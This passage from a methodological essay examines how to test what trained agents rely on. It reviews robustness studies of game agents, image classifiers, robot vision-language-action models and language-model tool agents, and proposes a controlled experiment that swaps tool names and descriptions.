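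The program then looks for critical states, where the agent's estimate of future reward is higher than in any state it could reach in one move. In these states, the agent is often about to complete part of the task. Starting from each one, the program sets a feature to an unusual value and runs the original agent and the policies with restricted input. If they all fail, the altered task may be impossible. If the original agent fails and a policy that ignores some feature succeeds, the program flags the state as one where relying on that feature is harmful.

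The researchers tried this on a taxi game in which a description of the passenger usually indicates the destination. They trained an agent to use the description and ignore the destination, so they knew in advance what ReCCoVER should find. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each possible destination, where the agent was about to drop off its passenger. It flagged none of the states where the agent was picking up a passenger, since the destination doesn't matter there. After the researchers trained a new agent to use the real destination once the passenger was on board, ReCCoVER flagged no states.

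A second game involved a traffic light and a car in front. One agent had learned to copy the car, so it ran a red light when the car did. A policy that ignored the car's action stopped correctly. But the researchers couldn't delete that input entirely, because an agent needs it at other times to avoid a crash. They trained a new agent to ignore the car's action only at a red light, and ReCCoVER flagged nothing. They also trained this agent with a car that sometimes ran red lights, so the improvement can't be attributed to the change in features alone.

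Comparing policies that had access to different features is a direct way to study reliance, and it lets researchers answer an objection that they could not answer from a fall in score alone. The evidence is still limited to small worlds. The test runs lasted three steps in the taxi game and one in the traffic game, which is too short to show damage that builds up slowly. The taxi game has five features and therefore 32 possible subsets, and the researchers trained policies on only four, which they chose by hand. An Atari screen with dozens of objects would have far too many subsets to train a policy on each.

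### Image classifiers and the missing arrow

Research on image classifiers shows that a remedy can work without the supposed mechanism. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) showed networks pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Standard networks usually classified these pictures by texture. Training on pictures repainted in various artistic styles made the networks use shape more often and made them more robust to most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, though not to blur. The obvious explanation was that relying on shape had made them robust.

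Mummadi and colleagues (2021) tested that interpretation in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* They raised shape bias in several ways by training networks on different combinations of natural images, edge maps and repainted images. Networks needed repainted images to become highly robust, but their robustness did not clearly correlate with their shape bias. The researchers concluded that the varied styles in the training data made the networks robust, and that the increase in shape bias was a by-product.

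This means that the training method affected both reliance and damage, but reliance itself had little or no effect on damage. Anyone who had studied only standard training and training on repainted images would have found the pattern that the remedy claim predicts. The same could be true of replay buffers. Changing the bricks' attention share by several unrelated methods, such as altering the reward or the variety of brick colours in training, would show whether damage depends on the share itself or only on how it was changed.

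The measurement of texture reliance is also uncertain. When cues conflict, the test measures which cue a network follows, rather than whether it needs that cue. A network might follow texture in most conflicts and still recognise nearly everything without it. Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, instead suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time and measured how well the networks still performed. They found that standard networks relied mainly on local shape.

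A measure based on damage, like theirs, can't independently predict the damage from the same kind of suppression. But their work does show that a conclusion about what a network relies on can reverse when the measure changes. If it is that uncertain what a network relies on, any causal claim about the effects of that reliance is uncertain too.

### Counting trained agents

Two agents can differ considerably even when only the random seed of their training differs. Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents with each of eight algorithms on versions of Space Invaders, Amidar and Breakout that they could edit. They made dozens of changes, such as moving a shield or removing an enemy, in 30 states of each game. For every altered state, they measured how similar the ten agents' choices were:

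R = 1 − JSD / log₂N

N is the number of agents. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the agents choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they disagree. If all ten agents always move left, R is 1. If five always move left and five always move right, the JSD is 1 bit and R = 1 − 1/3.32 ≈ 0.70. R can't reach zero in a game with few actions. In Breakout, which has four actions, R is still about 0.4 when ten agents disagree as much as possible.

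Avery and colleagues found that agents with high scores did not necessarily behave alike. In Space Invaders, DQN agents scored well but often chose different actions from one another, while agents trained with Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, scored well and behaved more alike. Some barely trained agents also behaved alike, but only because they kept repeating the same action.

R shows that one trained agent is a poor guide to what other agents trained with the same algorithm will do in an altered game. An experimenter who wants to draw conclusions about DQN should therefore treat each trained agent as one observation, however many games it plays. Because R compares actions and not scores, it doesn't directly show how much the damage from an alteration varies between agents.

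The cost of ignoring this is easy to calculate. Let σ_a be the standard deviation of the loss between agents, and σ_e the standard deviation between games played by the same agent. With A agents and E games each, the standard error of the average loss is:

√(σ_a² / A + σ_e² / (A × E))

Suppose σ_a is 0.20 and σ_e is 0.30. Three agents playing 100 games each give a standard error of about 0.12. Treating the 300 games as independent would give about 0.02 and far too much confidence in the result. Ten agents playing ten games each give 0.07, which is more precise with a third as many games. Playing more games per agent reduces only the σ_e term.

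The right unit also depends on the claim. It is the trained agent for a claim about the effect of buffer size on DQN, and the algorithm for a claim about value-based algorithms in general, as in the main Breakout comparison.

### A checklist for published claims

1. Decide whether the researchers are making the harm claim, the reliance claim or the remedy claim. Advice about how to train agents is a remedy claim, and it needs agents whose training someone changed.
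2. Check how they measured reliance. The measure should come from ordinary play and should not include the loss it is meant to predict. A second measure of a different kind should give the same ranking of agents.
3. Make sure that the reliance scores and the losses come from the same trained agents.
4. Look for a control alteration, and for evidence that it could have hurt an agent that used the control feature.
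5. List everything else that differs between the robust agents and the brittle ones, including skill, network size, memory and training data. Each item is a rival explanation unless the experiment rules it out.
6. If the researchers changed reliance, consider what else the same change could have done. The case is much better if several unrelated ways of lowering reliance all reduce the damage.
7. Work out whether the alteration could reach the agent's input at all. If it couldn't, a steady score is guaranteed.
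8. Find out how the researchers chose the alterations. Changes designed around what one agent ignores will favour that agent.
9. Compare scores in the ordinary game. An agent that has barely learned the task has little to lose, and a remedy that ruins ordinary play is not worth much.
10. Test the new agents on other features as well, in case they have replaced one fragile cue with another.
11. Count the trained agents in each group, or the algorithms if the claim is about algorithms. Thousands of games from three agents are still three observations.

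## Running the test on robots and language-model agents

A Breakout agent receives only a small picture. A robot may also receive a written instruction and readings from its joints, while a language-model agent works from requests, descriptions of software tools and records of its earlier steps. The test procedure stays the same, but altering words is harder than recolouring bricks, because new words can change what the agent ought to do.

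| Input | Measuring reliance on ordinary inputs | Target alteration | Control alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | Saliency of image regions | Move the camera | Change the table's texture |
| Instruction | Saliency of the words | Name a different object in the same scene | Reword the instruction |
| Tool description | Saliency of the description when the agent picks a tool | Make the description false | Make an unused tool's description false |
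| Memory | Saliency of each stored entry | Replace an entry the task needs | Replace an entry about something else |

### Moving a robot's camera

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most learn by copying demonstrations instead of by trial and error. Researchers often score them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by barely visible shifts in where objects start, so a model can score above 90% by memorising movements.

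In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered seven aspects of these tasks one at a time and tested ten models. Their benchmark contains 10,030 altered tasks, of which 1,537 have a rewritten instruction, according to *DIVA* (2026). The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the models and leaves out two of the alterations, image noise and a new layout of objects.

| Model | Ordinary | Camera moved | Robot starts in a new pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Background changed |
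|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |

The background is the closest thing to a control, since the task doesn't depend on it. When the background changed, OpenVLA lost two-thirds of its success, while OpenVLA-OFT lost only 5%. OpenVLA's failure with a moved camera may therefore reflect general fragility.

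OpenVLA-OFT receives images from a fixed camera and from another on the robot's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT_w receives only the fixed camera's images, so it has to rely on them more. The camera alteration moves only the fixed camera. Fei and colleagues' figures therefore fill the four cells of the test, although the researchers did not set out to run it:

| | Fixed camera moved | Background changed |
|---|---|---|
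| **Fixed camera only** | −82% | −3% |
| **Fixed and wrist cameras** | −39% | −5% |

The extra loss associated with relying on the fixed camera is about 46 percentage points. Reliance here comes from the design of the models, so it doesn't depend on a saliency method or on the damage. But there is only one model in each row, and the wrist camera may also have changed what the model learned about everything else. In a harsher test, Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's image with a black frame. Three models with wrist cameras succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time, but they almost never succeeded when both images were black.

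The 2025 success rates are out of date. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% across all LIBERO-Plus alterations, with 96.2% for new starting poses and 91.2% for reworded instructions, but 60.9% for moved cameras. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) passes each instruction through a planner first, so rewordings never reach the part that moves the arm. Its steady performance under rewording therefore doesn't show whether that part relies on wording. The model's success rate with moved cameras was 9.8%.

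### Does the robot use its instruction?

Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25.3 points on average, less than most of the other alterations did. Fei and colleagues suspected that some of the models barely used language, because the scene alone usually indicates the task. The smaller drop therefore may not mean that the models understand language well.

Rewording can't separate these explanations, because both predict success. A blank instruction is better but still ambiguous, since a model that understands language might sensibly guess the usual task. The decisive test gives a different instruction in the same scene:

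| Instruction | If the model understands it | If the model goes by the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Does the usual task | Does the usual task |
| Blank | May stop, or may guess the usual task | Does the usual task |
| Names another object in the scene | Goes to the new object | Goes to the usual object |

With blank instructions, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO's object tasks as it did with the original ones, and it got significantly worse only on the long tasks. Fei and colleagues then changed the object named in the instructions, for example replacing "alphabet soup" in "pick up the alphabet soup" with the tomato sauce, which was also on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. The success rate alone would not show that the models were ignoring the change, because a model could also fail by reaching for the new object and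 then botching the unfamiliar grasp.

LIBERO-PRO has similar results for three models. Averaging the individual tasks on the *LIBERO PRO Webpage* gives these success rates:

| Model | Ordinary | Instruction reworded | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| π₀ | 92% | 92% | under 1% | 0% |
| π₀.₅ | 97% | 96% | 21% | 1% |

These figures contradict the paper's introduction, which describes the models as severely sensitive to paraphrase. Zhou and colleagues also describe a model reaching for the salad dressing after receiving a string of random letters, and closing its gripper on empty air after they removed the bottle. Like the CoinRun agents, these robots fail when something moves because they don't use its current position. The changed tasks can involve new objects as well as new goals, so they test language less precisely than asking for the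 tomato sauce does.

Fei and colleagues go too far in concluding that models tend to ignore instructions completely. The ten tasks in the LIBERO-Goal suite share one scene, so a model that ignored its instructions would usually do the wrong task, but OpenVLA averaged 98% success there. It may use the instruction as a label for picking out a memorised movement, without connecting the words to the objects on the table.

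A newer benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that the words of an instruction matter. It tested seven models under 22 alterations, each at three strengths, and paired every altered episode with an ordinary one. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two-thirds of its ordinary success under paraphrases, typos and vague wording, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained competing content. Extra words could not have affected a model that ignored the text, but OpenVLA-OFT may have failed because the text was unfamiliar rather than because it followed the wrong part.

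All 22 alterations in LIBERO-MOR reduced the models' success on average. The mildest, adding an irrelevant object, reduced it by about a fifth, so some of the one-third loss under paraphrase may be unrelated to language.

Training a model without instructions instead tests whether it can infer the task from the scene. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained on images alone had a success rate of 44.6% across 24 kinds of task, compared with 47.8% for one that also had instructions. This shows that the scenes reveal most of the tasks, but not that the second model ignored its instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) builds a benchmark from alternative instructions that are feasible in familiar scenes, and finds that models often repeat well-practised movements instead. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines the reverse problem, in which instructions override what the robot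 sees.

### Measuring a legged robot's sensors first

None of these robot benchmarks measured reliance on ordinary inputs before altering them. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this for a simulated four-legged robot in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*. They used reinforcement learning to train the robot to trot, bound and get up after a fall. Its inputs were nine kinds of sensor reading, totaling 64 numbers.

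The researchers scored each reading xᵢ with Integrated Gradients, taking zero as the baseline:

G(xᵢ) = Σⱼ | xᵢ × (1/25) Σₖ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ |, with each gradient taken at (k/25)x

Fⱼ is the command to joint j, and k runs from 1 to 25, so the gradients are taken at 25 points between zero and the actual readings. Below-average scores were then set to zero, and the rest were added up over the whole movement and averaged within each kind of sensor. Joint positions, body orientation, and the body's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80% of the total.

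Next, they trained new robots. Those with only the important readings achieved 94.7% of the full robot's performance at getting up, 99.1% at trotting and 93.7% at bounding. Those with only the other five kinds of reading reached 11.7% of the full robot's forward speed when trotting and 5.9% when bounding. They sometimes learned to get up, but much less often.

The ranking clearly identified useful sensors. However, the robots with only the important readings began training from specially chosen poses, while those with all the readings began from random ones, so the poses may account for some of the good performance.

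The experiment doesn't test brittleness because the robots were new. Yu and colleagues could test the prediction by freezing the original robot's joint-position readings while it trots, then freezing its foot-contact readings as a control.

The zero baseline could distort the results of that test, because a sensor that normally reads close to zero can get a low score and still make the robot fall when it breaks. Suppose a command equals 5a + b, and the usual readings are a = 0.1 and b = 2. The scores are 0.5 for a and 2 for b, but an error in a changes the command five times as much as an error of the same size in b.

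In LIBERO-MOR, three models kept 7% or less of their ordinary success under the most severe loss of joint readings, while the success of the other four hardly changed as the loss grew. Chen and colleagues recommend follow-up tests of the models' state inputs. These tests should include checking whether those four models receive the readings at all.

### Requests, procedures and tools

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file reader or a calendar, and reading what they return. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered four of the agent's inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, and the descriptions of the tools. For each input, they removed needed information, added irrelevant information or made some of the information incorrect, which gives 12 combinations. They ran ten models on 25 tasks from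 APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work across many software applications.

The average score fell by 22% on APEX-Agents and 26% on Toolathlon, but models with similar ordinary scores fell by very different amounts. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 84.0 to 80.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 88.0 to 47.0. Altered procedures and irrelevant additions did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while removing information from the user's request did by far the most on Toolathlon.

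Neither result is good evidence of reliance. When information is missing, the agent can succeed only by asking for it, so the drop in performance partly measures whether it asks. Irrelevant additions leave the solution unchanged, so they should serve as a control, but they were the most harmful type of change on APEX-Agents. The agents tested there seem easy to distract, which makes it harder to attribute their other failures to the input that Xu and colleagues altered.

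Some evidence suggests that failures are specific to an input. Across combinations of model and task, damage from two alterations of the same input was more strongly correlated than damage from the same type of alteration to two different inputs, after controlling for the model and its ordinary performance. The damage from one alteration can therefore help predict the damage from another alteration of the same input, but neither figure measures reliance separately from damage.

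In one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. Xu and colleagues suggest that a false description does more harm because it causes no error message. This is plausible, but the groups contained only 19, 19 and 23 cases. The net losses were four tasks in the first group and one in each of the others, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

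*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tool-calling tasks and 22 alterations. Typos and paraphrases lowered every model's score by less than 5 percentage points. Adding confusingly similar tools usually lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, making the first tool call fail lowered them by about 30, and giving misleading information about a tool's cost or speed lowered them by about 40.

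These categories differ in strength. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, while a misleading description is designed to attract the agent to the wrong tool. The ranking therefore doesn't show which input the agents rely on most. Their errors are better evidence of reliance. Agents often chose a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even when its description listed a higher cost, which suggests that they rely on names. The benchmark's versions with neutral names could serve as a matched control.

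The researchers also trained a small model on altered tasks. Its loss from misleading tool information fell from 45.0 to 33.1 points, and its loss from failed calls fell from 31.5 to 23.1, although the training included no failed calls. In a separate comparison, training on typos, paraphrases and similar tools raised accuracy on misleading information from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including misleading information in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. More than a third of that improvement was therefore achieved without training on misleading information, so lower reliance on that information probably doesn't explain all of it.

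### Screens and memories

Wu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *OS-SPEAR*, tested 22 agents that operate phones and computers by clicking and typing. They took 1,000 screenshots with known correct actions and altered either the picture or the accompanying text. Averaging the success rates they list for the 22 agents gives:

| Alteration | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.7% |
| Other parts of the screen blacked out | 52.0% |
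| Screen zoomed in | 54.6% |
| Strongest random noise | 55.6% |
| Agent's past actions in shuffled order | 61.8% |
| Steps for the task in shuffled order | 63.8% |
| Unrelated memories | 57.9% |
| Steps for an unrelated task | 47.7% |

Blacking out and zooming both left the correct target visible. Wu and colleagues conclude from the losses that agents "heavily rely on the completeness of visual inputs". The agents may use the surrounding buttons to work out where they are, but black rectangles are unlike any normal screen, which could also cause errors. The average loss from zooming is also only about a point larger than the loss from the strongest noise. A better test would measure how much each agent uses the surroundings on ordinary screens, then replace those surroundings with plausible buttons from another app.

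Success rates rose for 20 of the 22 agents when their past actions were shuffled. Wu and colleagues interpret this as insensitivity to the order of events. But a shuffled record still contains the actions, and a shuffled list of steps still tells the agent what to do, so both may have helped by adding information. Their results don't include a comparison with the same text in the right order, which would be needed to isolate the effect of order.

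The two kinds of unrelated text make a better comparison. Memories about identity or emotions lower the agents' performance by less than a point on average, while steps for another task lower it by 11 points. Extra text is therefore not harmful in itself, and the agents seem to act on text that looks like instructions. The averages don't support the paper's claim that unrelated memories significantly degrade performance.

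| Study | Reliance measured before the damage? | Nearest thing to a control | How the researchers interpret the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-Plus* | No | Changed background | As reliance on memorised positions |
| *LIBERO-PRO* | No | Reworded instruction | As memorisation |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | Removing less important sensors | As evidence of which sensors learning requires |
| *AgentPerturb* | No | Irrelevant additions | As sensitivity to each input |
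| *AgentRobustBench* | No | Paraphrases | As fragility in each part of tool use |
| *OS-SPEAR* | No | Unrelated memories | As reliance on complete screens |

### Studies that predict before they alter

A few studies from 2026 come closer to measuring reliance first and then altering the feature. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) inferred from a language model's choices which attribute of the options influenced it most, and compared this with the attribute the model named. In one setting, where the model chose between drugs, the two differed in 314 cases. Removing the inferred attribute changed GPT-5-mini's choice in 59.2% of these cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. Making the options equal on the inferred or named attribute instead changed the choice in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases, respectively, so the result doesn't depend on the strange gap that removal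 leaves in the text.

This is good evidence that ordinary behaviour can predict the effect of an alteration, and the stated attribute serves as a control on the same cases. But the outcome is a changed choice rather than a failed task.

*TRACER* (2026) measures effects later in the agent's run. Its agent can hold only a limited amount of text and must decide how much of each tool's output to keep. A second model predicts how the later cost would change if the agent kept one tool's output in full. The researchers then replayed the agent from the same point with and without the full output. Predicted and actual differences had a rank correlation of 0.66, and the predicted direction was right 84% of the time. But the second model forecasts the effect directly, so the study doesn't test whether a measure of reliance would predict it.

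*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports gradient-based scores and also tests agents with altered memories. Altering raw records of past tasks clearly hurt the agents' performance, while altering condensed lessons had much less effect. Some of the gradient scores come from open Qwen3 models, and some of the alteration results come from GPT-5.2, whose gradients outsiders can't compute, so those scores and performance drops come from different models.

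*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) examines how a score for reliance on text can split across repeated copies of an instruction, which can make each copy look unimportant. A survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), concludes that the methods it covers for tracing an agent's use of information do not show whether dependence on that information changes task outcomes.

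### An experiment with one tool-using agent

The missing experiment could use an agent that answers questions about a shop's orders. It has one tool for current orders and one for archived orders, plus a calendar and a currency converter that most questions don't require. Each order tool has a name and a description, both of which are normally accurate. The agent should run on an open-weight model so that the experimenter can compute gradients.

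If there is only one agent, each row of the test is a group of tasks instead of an agent. The experimenter runs 600 ordinary tasks and measures how strongly the words in the tools' names and descriptions influence the agent's first choice of tool. The 200 tasks where descriptions have the largest share of the influence form one row, and the 200 where names have the largest share form the other. The experimenter fixes these groups before altering anything.

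A separate set of tasks can check the measure. If the tools are called "A" and "B", the agent has to use the descriptions to choose well, and if the descriptions are blank, it has to use the names. When the agent succeeds, the measured shares should shift toward the descriptions in the first case and toward the names in the second.

The experimenter then repeats the 400 tasks under each of three alterations. The first swaps the descriptions of the two order tools and keeps each name with the right program. The second swaps the names and keeps each description with the right program. The third, a control, swaps the descriptions of the calendar and the currency converter.

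| | Order tools' descriptions swapped | Order tools' names swapped | Unused tools' descriptions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks with high reliance on descriptions** | Large loss | Little or no loss | Little or no loss |
| **Tasks with high reliance on names** | Little or no loss | Large loss | Little or no loss |

The first two columns would show the double dissociation that wasn't possible in Breakout. If both groups lost about the same amount under each swap, the agent might well use names and descriptions, but the measure would have failed to predict when it uses them.

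Another 50 tasks that require the calendar or the converter would serve as a positive control, because swapping those descriptions should cause failures on them. The equivalence test for the negative control also needs enough tasks. If a tenth of a row's 200 tasks change outcome, half in each direction, the standard error is √(0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.022. The 90% confidence interval extends about 3.7 percentage points either side of zero, which fits within a margin of 5 points.

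The agent may notice that a tool has returned the wrong orders and try the other tool, so the experimenter should record the first choice, the final answer and the amount of text the agent generates. In AgentPerturb, Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more text on average when Xu and colleagues had altered an input. An agent that always recovers would show no loss in its final score, even if its first choices followed the predicted pattern exactly. The experimenter could then run the tasks again with the agent limited to one tool call.
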